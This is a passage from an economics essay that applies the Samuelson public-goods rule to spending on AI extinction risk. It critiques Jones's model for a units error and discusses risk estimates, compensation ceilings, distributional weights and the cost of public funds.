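These results are inconsistent with the price people put on risk. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points. With a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth only $25,000 to each person. The first dollars are somewhat more effective than the average, but at their rate $86,000 still buys a reduction worth only about $35,000, so the Samuelson rule implies spending nothing. Yet the model's solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. This costs each person about $136,000 and lowers the risk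 by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as one period. Jones correctly counts a year's GDP as a tenth of the period's income in the risk formula, but sets the value of life at 180 times the period's income instead of 180 times a single year's. Benefits are therefore ten times too large relative to costs. With both in the same units, the product in the test for zero spending is 0.3 rather than 3, so the efficient amount in the baseline is zero. It would also fall to zero in most of the simulated cases.

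This point follows arithmetically from Jones's own inputs, and neither Lashkari nor Chevalier raises it. The numbers come from his March 2025 draft, and his August 2025 slides contain the same test and results. Jones (2025) published the final version as chapter 16 of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. The chapter's abstract keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

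Spending can still be justified after the correction. The solution depends only on the product of the initial risk and the value of life, so a risk ten times larger offsets a value of life ten times smaller. With this smaller value of life, efficient spending is 15.8 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 5 percent. If the other inputs stay at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. The argument that even a 1 percent risk justifies enormous spending therefore holds only if spending reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes.

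### What money can buy

Small sums may be far more effective per dollar than large ones. In Jones's baseline, the first $100 million of safety spending lowers the risk by about 1 in 90 million, but would have to lower it by about 1 in 34 million to be worth the money to Americans. Jones has no data to support the 1 in 90 million figure. His formula also makes the thousandth billion dollars almost as productive as the first, whereas real programmes can start with the cheapest and most promising work. The first few billion dollars could therefore be a bargain even if spending a year's GDP would be a waste.

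Shulman and Thornley estimate the effectiveness of their package without measuring it. They ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 5 in 1,000 is a better estimate. That may well be right, but they give no argument that would persuade a reader who doubts it. Chevalier contrasts AI with asteroids, where the means of protection is much better defined. In 2022 NASA hit a harmless asteroid with a spacecraft and changed its path. No comparable test exists of whether a method would keep a future AI system under control.

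Discussing proposals to slow AI development, the economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. He picks a value for its productivity that fits the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's worked example has a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during an 18-month burst of progress. At the fitted value, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. But if the research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can keep the monthly hazard below about 1 percent without delaying development by more than a year.

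A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), shows how much the answer depends on such judgments. In its scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. These are reductions of 32 and 44 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the company's services over the scenario's 18 months. Even if those services were worth a tenth of US GDP, the loss would be less than 2 percent of one year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of the danger. The two sets of assumptions about effectiveness therefore differ by a factor of at least fifty, and no measurement supports one over the other.

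*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence that experts think safety measures can reduce AI risks. It reports a survey of 272 specialists, conducted in several rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures were taken. With practical measures in place, only five remained above that level, including the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. But the survey counted any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, and measures that would prevent such an event might do little to prevent extinction.

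Another objection is that it may not be possible to buy safety separately from slower AI development. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, which he thinks will not happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari asks whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect the pace. If they are right, the MRT must include the output people lose by having weaker AI for longer. A budget for safety research would then be only part of the cost, perhaps a small part.

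### How large the risk is

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

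Individual estimates go much higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both for outcomes they described only as catastrophic. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports that the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the probability of extinction at about 50 percent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

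The newest estimates come from AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the researchers' survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among the researchers. The agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same human writing, including the surveys and the arguments about them.

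None of these numbers quite matches the rule's π, which covers only the death of everyone. Most of the questions also cover outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Few of the questions set a time limit, while Jones's model covers the next ten years, and a person who gives 5 percent for all future AI may give much less for that period.

Lashkari also doubts the survey answers. He lists reasons people misjudge small probabilities, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is worded, and quotes critics who say that the survey's questions reflect the views of people already worried about extinction. He suggests that economists might allow for ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. In one such approach, people choose the action with the best result under the worst probabilities they consider plausible. This need not lead to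 more spending on safety research. If the worst plausible case is one in which the risk is high and research achieves nothing, people using this approach would judge the spending by a case in which the money is wasted.

### Would people really pay this much?

Jones supports his use of the VSL with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when the death rate was about 0.3 percent, and many experts put the danger from AI at least that high. He admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier model he built with two colleagues, people would be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44 percent.

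Chevalier objects that people who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, which they cannot do against extinction. She therefore looks at asteroids, a shared danger like an AI catastrophe. By her rough calculation, the United States spent at most $3 billion over ten years, which lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. At that value, a cut of 1 in 10,000 in the risk from AI would be worth about $26 billion to Americans rather than $340 billion.

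The asteroid budget is poor evidence of what people would pay. Buying protection at $0.75 million per life shows that the government values a life at that much or more. It would show that the government values a life at no more than that only if it had turned down more protection at a similar price, and Chevalier says that more protection may have cost more per life. In a survey she cites, only 9 percent of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA. Her other explanation for the low spending is that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge. This is more worrying for AI, because voters cannot look up the probability of a catastrophe.

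A valuation can also be far higher than Jones's. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner would give up 70 percent or more of everyone's yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Most of the difference arises because the planner expects AI to make everyone enormously rich if all goes well, whereas Jones bases his VSL on the life of an average American today.

Some readers object to the whole method because there are cheaper ways to save a life. One reader, discussing *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, points to charities that save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. That is a good reason for a donor to give to those charities, but the Samuelson rule is based on how much the people exposed to a risk would give up for their own protection. By that test, spending $1,000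 on a safer car can be worthwhile even though the money would save more lives elsewhere.

### What the world spends now

Figures for current spending are scarce. According to the same forum post, global spending on AI safety in 2024 was just over $100 million, though this is a weak source for such a basic figure. The total also depends on what counts as safety. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP, or about $300 billion a year. If companies spent 5 percent of that on making their systems safer, it would come to $15 billion a year. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligent AI, and that Bengio and other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For comparison, Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

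In an interview for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (Gilson 2026), Jones said that he could not say what the right amount was but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The lowest figure in his slides is a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year, which he calls straightforward to justify. To be justified at a VSL of $10 million, each year's $100 billion would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 34,000. That reduction is one part in 1,700 of the total risk if the risk is 5 percent, the researchers' median, but almost a third of it if the risk is 1 in 10,000.

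## When the risk is too large for a marginal rule

The Samuelson rule is a marginal rule, made for very small changes. It suits a safety budget that grows by a billion dollars at a time, because each addition changes the risk of extinction only slightly. The decision to build a new kind of AI system may be all or nothing. If the system would add 10 percentage points to the risk, society takes on all 10 or none, and the amount of money a person would trade for each additional point can change a great deal over an increase that large.

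Miguel, from the earlier example, consumes the American average. His utility is 7 − 1/c, the function that Jones uses for a risk aversion of 2, with today's average consumption counted as 1. He now has a utility of 6 and values a year of life at six years' consumption. At that rate, a 10 percent risk of death costs him the equivalent of 60 percent of his consumption. If an AI system carried this risk and doubled his consumption, his expected utility would be 0.9 × (7 − 1/2), or 5.85, so he would be better off without it. Comparing the 100 percent gain in consumption with the 60 percent cost would wrongly favor the system.

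For a choice of this size, we have to compare totals. We can add up the least each person would accept to bear the whole risk, and build the system only if its total gain exceeds that sum. Or we can add up the most each person would pay to avoid the whole risk, and stop the system if that sum exceeds the gain. Both tests reduce to the Samuelson rule for very small changes, but they can give opposite answers for large ones.

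### The compensation one person needs

Miguel is as well off with the system as without it if his expected utility stays at 6:

*(1 − π) × (7 − 1/c) = 6, so c = (1 − π) / (1 − 7π).*

For a 1 percent risk he needs about 6 percent more consumption, which is close to what the marginal rate gives. For a 5 percent risk he needs 46 percent more, and for a 10 percent risk he needs three times as much as he has now. At 14 percent he needs 43 times as much. At one in seven (14.3 percent) the denominator reaches zero, and no amount of consumption is enough.

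No payment could compensate Miguel for a one-in-seven chance of death, because this utility function has a ceiling. His utility is already 6 and would stay below 7 however rich he became. The risk takes away a seventh of his expected utility, which leaves him with less than 6 whatever he is paid.

His price rises steeply well before that point. Once he has been fully compensated for a 10 percent risk, he requires 11 times as much for the next small increase as he did for the first. Most of this rise occurs because extra money is worth less to him as his consumption grows. At three times his present consumption, another dollar gives him a ninth of the utility it gives him today.

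With log utility there is no ceiling, so enough extra consumption can compensate for any risk short of certain death. A 10 percent risk would require 95 percent more consumption, and a 50 percent risk would require about 400 times today's level. With a risk aversion of 3 the ceiling is lower, and no amount of consumption can compensate for a risk of one in 13 or more. The existence of a ceiling is an assumption, because the evidence on how people trade money against risk comes from people with ordinary incomes and doesn't establish the value of a life with 400 times the consumption.

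When people differ in wealth, a ceiling can make it impossible to compensate the richest. Suppose that Paula, Miguel and Rita, who consume 0.5, 1 and 3 times the average, face a system with a 5 percent risk. Paula would accept it for 15 percent more consumption and Miguel for 46 percent. Rita is so close to the ceiling that no payment can compensate her for a risk above one in 21, or about 4.8 percent. The total compensation the three require is therefore infinite, and if society insists on compensating everyone, Rita alone can block the system whatever it would produce.

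### Paying to remove a risk and being paid to bear it

Now suppose that the 10 percent risk already exists and Miguel can pay to remove it. His expected utility is 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. He would have the same utility with no risk and a consumption of 0.625, so he would give up at most 37.5 percent of his consumption to remove the risk. But if he did not already face the risk, he would need 200 percent more consumption to accept it.

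| Risk | Most he would pay to remove it | Value at today's marginal rate | Least he would take to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% of consumption | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 23% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 60% | 200% |
| 1 in 7 | 46% | 86% | No amount is enough |

This gap is consistent with rational choice. Miguel can pay only out of what he has, while compensation has no such limit. Each dollar also matters less to him the richer he is, so losing a given sum hurts him more than gaining it would help.

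The outcome can therefore depend on who holds the right. With consumption of $40,000 a year, Miguel would pay up to $15,000 a year to prevent a 10 percent risk and would need $80,000 a year to consent to it. Suppose the system is worth $40,000 a year to its owners for every person exposed, after allowing for the risk to themselves. If the public has a right not to be exposed, the owners cannot afford to buy its consent, and nobody builds the system. If the owners have a right to build, they go ahead, because the public cannot afford to buy them out. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, given who starts with the right.

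With a risk of 1 in 100,000, what a person would pay to avoid the risk and what they would need to be paid to accept it are both about $2.40 a year, and who holds the right affects who pays but rarely what happens. AI companies do not currently have to pay the public for exposing it to a risk of extinction, so in effect they hold the right. A study that asks people what they would pay for safety assumes this arrangement, and it will find a smaller value for a large risk than a study that asks what they would need to be paid to accept it.

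### How much one-time risk is worth taking

Miguel's compensation shows what a system would have to deliver. Jones starts from what it might deliver and works back to the highest risk worth taking. In this second model of his 2023 paper, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or, in the extreme case, becomes unlimited immediately. He also considers an AI that halves mortality. These are the cutoffs:

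| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2, going from 10 percent growth to unlimited consumption raises the cutoff by only about 2 percentage points. In Jones's formula, total future utility is 325 without the AI, 342 with 10 percent growth and 350 with unlimited consumption. A 7.1 percent risk of losing everything reduces the 350 to 325, so that is the cutoff. It is half of Miguel's one in seven because ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling on utility, only more slowly.

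With log utility or anything less curved, the cutoff risk for unlimited consumption is 100 percent, so any chance of survival would make the gamble worthwhile. Jones calls this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer risk aversion above 1.

Longer lives change the result because they add years of utility, and the ceiling applies only to the utility of each year. Halving mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The value of the future rises by less, because Jones discounts later years by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, on top of mortality. A constant yearly benefit is then worth 50 times one year's benefit at the old mortality rate and 67 times at the new one. This makes the future a third more valuable, so a planner could accept a 25 percent chance of losing it. Faster growth raises that figure to 29 or 30 percent.

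These high cutoffs depend on the risky AI being the only way to halve mortality. If ordinary medicine would halve it just as soon, the cutoff for 10 percent growth would fall from 29 percent to 4.3 percent. The discount rate also has a large effect. When Jones lowers it and keeps a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, since there is more future to lose. If mortality halves, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that increase comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

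The analysis so far gives every death the same weight, even in an extinction. Jones notes that his planner is indifferent between a tenth of the population dying and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, whereas many people feel that extinction is worse. A planner who shared that feeling would accept less risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives a reason for the distinction: people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction also kills the children. If that is right, longer lives and extinction are not quite comparable, and the cutoffs with halved mortality are too high for anyone who cares about descendants.

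### A much lower tolerance

Growiec and Prettner find far lower cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine that an AI takes over all important decisions and then either kills everyone or makes everyone enormously rich. In their baseline, consumption grows by 30 percent a year with the AI and 1.75 percent without it, risk aversion is 1.5, and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the planner should build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. The cutoff falls to about 0.001 percent if risk aversion is 2, and rises to 45 percent with log utility.

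Another version of the model has the danger come later. In the baseline, a planner would build the AI even if it made extinction certain, provided extinction came no earlier than 196 years after the takeover. This is nearly the same result as refusing a risk of 0.28 percent, though it sounds much more reckless. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of the future. With log utility, the planner would accept certain extinction after only 42 years. If instead the risk keeps rising as consumption grows, a planner with the baseline risk aversion would never build the AI.

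The baseline cutoff is so low mainly because of the value the model puts on being alive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is worth nothing. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that comes to $17 million for a single year of life, against the $250,000 behind Jones's figure of 6. (A multiple of 47,000 is close to the number of dollars that an average American consumes in a year, as if life became worthless at one dollar a year.)

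If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the same model gives a cutoff of about 16 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 8 percent at 2. Both cutoffs still allow substantial risk. Growiec and Prettner call their baseline risk aversion realistic, and by itself it is, but the value of life that comes with it is far above anything in the evidence on VSLs. This is much less of a problem for the log-utility result, where a year of life is worth only about 11 years of consumption.

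Growiec and Prettner also reply to Jones's argument from longer lives. They treat it as equivalent to the argument that AI might protect humanity from other threats to its existence, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. They answer that the risks AI could remove are tiny compared with the risk it would create, since humanity could expect to survive natural threats for at least a few hundred thousand years. But Jones's argument concerns ordinary deaths from cancer and heart disease. In his model these kill 1 percent of people every year, thousands of times the natural risk of extinction, so their reply leaves out most of the benefit he has in mind.

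### When there is more than one catastrophe to avert

The analysis so far treats AI as the only danger, but governments also face pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that governments cannot evaluate large projects to avert such dangers one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless society averts them. Relative risk aversion is 2, and averting either catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption both today and at the later date.

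If society averts neither catastrophe, a quarter of its consumption will be left. It would pay up to 40 percent of its consumption to avert one of the two. This is more than the 33 percent it would pay if the other catastrophe did not exist, because people who expect to be poor value extra consumption more. It would pay only 60 percent to avert both, which is less than twice 40 percent. Averting either one alone is worthwhile, since it costs 35 percent. But the best policy is to avert exactly one, because after paying for the first, society would give up only 33 percent of its remaining consumption to avert the second, which also costs 35 percent.

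Dealing with the worst danger first and then considering the others can also lead to the wrong policy. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which society should avert the first if it can avert only one. Averting all three is better than averting only the first, but the best policy is to avert the second and third and leave the first alone.

The catastrophes in this example make people poorer without killing them. The main result also holds for extinction, as Miguel's utility function shows. Suppose that AI and an engineered virus each carry a separate 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and that removing either risk costs 30 percent of consumption. Miguel would pay up to 37.5 percent to remove one. His expected utility is 4.86 if society removes neither, 5.01 if it removes one and 4.96 if it removes both, so society should again remove only one.

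The finding that other dangers raise the value of averting the first one does not apply here. Miguel would pay 37.5 percent to remove the risk from AI whether or not the virus exists, if he pays only when he survives. If he must pay in advance, the virus lowers the amount, because he may pay for protection from AI and then die of the virus. Relatedly, Growiec and Prettner conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

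Martin and Pindyck note that none of this matters for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there are not too many. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures would cost no more than about 0.13 percent of American GDP a year, so the government can judge it on its own. A plan to spend 15 percent of GDP on AI safety would leave much less money for every other danger, so the government would need to weigh it together with them.

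### Where the marginal rule still serves

The Samuelson rule requires the change in risk to be small, but the risk itself can be large. If humanity already faces a 20 percent risk of extinction, the rule can still be used to judge whether a cut to 19.9 percent is worth its cost, if each person's MRS is measured at the 20 percent risk and at present consumption. For someone like Miguel, compensation calculated from the marginal rate is within about 8 percent of the exact amount for a change of 1 percentage point, and much closer for smaller changes.

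Most decisions about AI after the decision to build it are marginal. For example, a developer can add a month of testing, a government can tighten a security requirement, and either can spend a little more on research.

The pace of development is another such choice, and it stays open even when a system passes the test for large risks. Jones notes that delaying the AI's use may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Suppose a system brings 10 percent growth and carries a one-time risk of 4 percent. That risk is below his cutoff of 4.9 percent, so society does better with the system than without it. But with his figures, waiting a year before switching it on is worthwhile if the year's work lowers the risk to 3.88 percent or less. Society loses little by waiting because consumption still grows by 2 percent that year and the high growth is only delayed, whereas extinction would destroy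 everything that follows.

Small risks can add up to a large one, however, and the price of risk has to rise along the way. Suppose an AI company releases ten systems, each of which raises consumption by 8 percent and adds a 1 percent risk of extinction. At today's price, Miguel needs about a 6 percent rise in consumption to accept each risk, so every release seems to pass. The first three do make him better off, but by then he is richer and his price for risk has gone up, so each further release makes him worse off. After all ten, he consumes more than twice as much as he does today, at a total extinction risk of 9.6 percent, and his expected utility is lower than if the company had released none.

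## Whose valuations enter the sum, and with what weight

The Samuelson rule adds up amounts of money, and a rich person will usually give up more money than a poor one for the same safety. In the society of Paula, Miguel and Rita, a year of life is worth $50,000 to Paula, $240,000 to Miguel and $2.4 million to Rita. All three are exposed to the risk, but Rita's valuation makes up 89 percent of the sum. This is why stopping the AI is efficient even though Paula and Miguel gain from the AI.

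If the three divided the same output equally, the efficient choice would be to run the AI for about half a year. Their tastes are the same in both cases, and only the ownership of the output has changed. Bar-Gill writes in *Willingness to Pay* that someone who judges policies by people's well-being would use willingness to pay only as a proxy for it, and that critics think wealth makes it a bad proxy.

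### How steeply the VSL rises with income

The size of the problem depends on the income elasticity of the VSL. In the model, 1 percent more consumption raises a person's utility by 1/v percent and lowers her marginal utility by γ percent, so her VSL rises by about γ + 1/v percent. For Miguel that is 2 + 1/6, or about 2.2 percent. Lashkari gives an empirical range of only 0.5 to 1 for this elasticity, so the example probably exaggerates Rita's influence. If Miguel's valuation stays the same, Rita's share of the sum falls to two thirds (her share of consumption) at an elasticity of 1 and to half at 0.5.

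A lower elasticity can also reverse the effect of inequality, which raises the sum when the elasticity is above 1, as in the example, and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1. At 1, the distribution makes no difference, because each dollar of consumption adds the same amount to the sum, whoever has it. At 0.5, the three valuations of a year of life add up to about $825,000 with the present incomes and $882,000 with equal ones, so a more equal society should be slightly more cautious about AI.

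The two kinds of evidence conflict. Most estimates of risk aversion are above 1, which in this model implies an elasticity above 1. One possible reason for the conflict is that American VSLs come mainly from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. These data cover few people as rich as Rita and hardly anyone who owns a large part of an AI company.

Economists have proposed several ways of dealing with unequal wealth, and these lead to very different decisions about AI. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10 percent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, they give the following results for the three-person society:

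| Method | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add up money valuations at present incomes | 0 | 0% |
| Divide output equally, then add up money valuations | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Weight each dollar by its marginal utility | 5.6 | 5.4% |
| Give everyone Miguel's VSL | 8.3 | 7.9% |
| Consider only the poorest person | 11.5 | 10.8% |

### Redistributing first

Samuelson argued that society should choose the distribution on ethical grounds and achieve it with lump-sum transfers. Money valuations are then unobjectionable, because they reflect a distribution that society has approved. If society approves of equal shares, half a year is the right answer.

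Real governments, however, have few lump-sum transfers to use. They would need to know how much people are able to earn, but they can observe only how much people do earn, and taxing earnings changes how much people work. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, also note that transaction costs often prevent transfers that would increase total utility. A calculation that assumes these transfers does not apply to a society in which they never happen.

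With AI, the missing payment may be very large. In *Hedging the Singularity*, the gains from a sudden jump in AI productivity go mainly to people who hold private shares in AI companies. In one case, output rises tenfold but the ordinary household's share of it falls to a twentieth of its former level, so the household's consumption halves. If the government then taxes the owners' consumption at 30 percent, loses 27 percent of the proceeds to waste and transfers the rest to the household, the household ends up with 3.5 times its original consumption. In a milder case, output rises by 50 percent and the household's share halves. The same wasteful tax then leaves the household only about 5 percent better off than before the jump.

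These payments replace lost income, but the household also faces a risk of death. To accept a 5 percent risk of extinction, Miguel would need 46 percent more consumption. The tenfold boom could generate enough to pay him that, but the milder one could not at this tax rate. He would also need some assurance beforehand that the owners will pay.

The paper's better-known result, that households without access to AI shares may veto efficient development, needs a correction. Andrew Chen, the economist who set up the AI system that generated most of the text, writes in his preface that the result is incorrect as stated and holds only if extinction risk is left out. The model also assigns extinction a utility of zero and every living household a negative utility, so a household would prefer extinction to any life at all. The result therefore concerns losing one's income to AI and doesn't show how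 people would vote on a risk of dying from it.

### Weighting the dollars

If the transfers will not happen, an economist can instead adjust the sum with distributional weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by the utility that a dollar brings them. With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to Paula as to Miguel, and a ninth as much to Rita as to Miguel. Another year of AI brings the three a combined loss of $8,900 without the weights and a gain of about $6,300 with them. With the weights, running the AI is worthwhile for 5.6 years.

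Unlike the unweighted sum, the weighted sum also depends on who receives the growth. If the whole gain went to Rita, the weighted total would be about −$5,100 and society should stop the AI. The total is zero when about 55 percent of the new output goes to Rita as owner and all three share the rest in proportion to their present consumption. The greater need of the poor therefore cannot justify taking a risk for AI growth if they will receive little of that growth.

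The main objection to the weights is that risk is a terrible way to redistribute money. With equal incomes, the efficient extinction risk is 0.5 percent, but with unequal incomes the weights raise it to 5.4 percent. Society accepts the extra risk only because AI growth gets some money to Paula. If Rita can pay the other two to stop, all three prefer that to another year of AI. The weights are defensible when such payments are impossible, and someone should check that before relying on the weights.

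The weights are also sensitive to γ. Rita's dollar counts 1/3 as much as Miguel's if γ is 1, and 1/27 as much if γ is 3.

### Choosing before you know who you are

Pratt and Zeckhauser derive similar weights by imagining people who must agree on safety spending before they know how rich they will be or what dangers they will face. The philosopher John Rawls called this position the veil of ignorance. Each person has the same chance of becoming Paula, Miguel or Rita, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

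Such a person would still spend somewhat more to save a rich life than a poor one, because wealth makes life better. In the example, a year of life brings Paula a utility of 5, Miguel 6 and Rita 6.67, so saving Rita is worth a third more than saving Paula. In money, Rita's valuation is 48 times Paula's, almost entirely because an extra dollar is worth less to Rita. Pratt and Zeckhauser correct for this difference by multiplying each person's willingness to pay by their marginal utility of income. For a public good they keep Samuelson's sum, but apply the same correction to both benefits and taxes. In the three-person case this again gives 5.6 years.

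They contrast safety with recreation. If rich people play tennis and poor people swim, adding up what everyone would pay may favour tennis courts even though a pool would bring more enjoyment. People behind the veil of ignorance would want to correct for all of the advantage that wealth gives the rich in decisions about recreation, whereas part of that advantage is legitimate in decisions about safety.

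Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest looking at smoking to measure that part without using money. They cite an estimate that smoking falls by 0.22 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. If the pleasure and danger of smoking do not depend on income, richer people must smoke less because they value staying alive more. But schooling and friends' habits also affect smoking, so the assumption is strong.

Pratt and Zeckhauser also correct for what they call the "dead-anyway" effect. A person who will probably die soon has little use for her money, so she may offer nearly all of it for a small chance of survival. Her high offer is a poor reason to spend other people's money on her. The effect matters little when comparing people who face the same catastrophe risk, because that risk lowers the value of everyone's money in the same proportion.

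Theorists disagree about whether people behind the veil would maximize expected utility. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would, and concluded that everyone's well-being counts equally. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off. *Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) takes a position between them. In the AI example, considering only the poorest person means following Paula's interests, which gives 11.5 years and an extinction risk of nearly 11 percent. But someone who feared the worst outcome, rather than the worst position in society, would refuse any added risk, because the worst outcome is dying in the catastrophe. The veil does not determine whether caution about being poor or caution about being killed should take priority.

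### One VSL for everybody

Governments mostly avoid these questions by using a single VSL for all their citizens. Shulman and Thornley do the same, using one US Department of Transportation figure to value a lower catastrophe risk for all Americans.

Reducing a risk that everyone shares lowers each person's risk by the same amount, so replacing individual values of a statistical life (VSLs) with their average leaves the sum unchanged. A uniform VSL shifts spending between groups only when a policy protects some of them more than others, as a clean-up in a poor neighbourhood does.

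The result depends on where the single figure comes from. The average value of a year of life across Paula, Miguel and Rita is about $897,000, which leads to stopping at once, while Miguel's $240,000 leads to running the AI for 8.3 years. Wage studies probably produce a figure closer to Miguel's, since they measure ordinary workers. Using his figure for all three would understate the sum by a third at an elasticity of 1 and by about an eighth at 0.5.

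Using the same VSL in every country can hurt the people it is meant to respect. Suppose a country's VSL is $625,000. Cutting each resident's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is then worth $62.50 to her, but $1,000 if valued at the American VSL. A government that used the American figure might tax each resident $500 for the cut, though she would much rather keep the money. If the United States paid, residents would get the risk reduction for free, and this objection would not apply.

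### The cost of raising the money

Taxes may raise the cost side of the rule. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1947 that a public project's benefits should exceed its direct cost, because the taxes that pay for it discourage work and other useful activity. Anthony Atkinson and Nicholas Stern added this to Samuelson's condition in 1974. In the simplest version, the sum of everyone's MRS must equal the MRT multiplied by the marginal cost of public funds, which is what society loses when the government raises one more dollar.

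If each dollar of public funds cost society $1.30 to raise, an AI safety programme with a budget of $10 billion would need benefits of $13 billion. With a VSL of $10 million, it would have to lower Americans' risk of extinction by 3.8 in a million instead of 2.9. This correction is small next to the uncertainty about what such a programme achieves. Economists also disagree about the cost of funds, partly because they define it in different ways.

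The American economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow replied that the distortion comes from redistribution, not from the public good. Suppose a safety programme is worth $10 to people who earn $50,000 and $20 to people who earn $100,000, and the government taxes each person exactly that amount. Someone whose income rises from the lower level to the higher pays $10 more in tax, but the protection is also worth $10 more to her. Her reward for earning more is the same as before the programme, so the programme gives her no reason to work less. The unmodified Samuelson rule then applies, without distributional weights, and society can debate redistribution separately.

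Kaplow's argument holds for any division of income if taxes match benefits and the public good does not alter how people choose between work and leisure. The first condition is less likely to hold in practice, because governments rarely adjust the tax schedule for each project and people on the same income may value safety very differently. If an ordinary rise in income tax funds the project, Paula and Rita are unlikely to pay in proportion to what each gains, and Pigou's correction and the question of weights both matter again.

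A legal requirement to test an AI system for longer involves little public spending, so Pigou's correction mostly does not apply. The requirement may still reduce output and therefore tax revenue, and the government would then have to replace the lost revenue.

### Caring about other people's safety

So far each person has valued only her own survival. Most people would also pay to protect others, but Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006) shows that adding these amounts to the sum can be a mistake.

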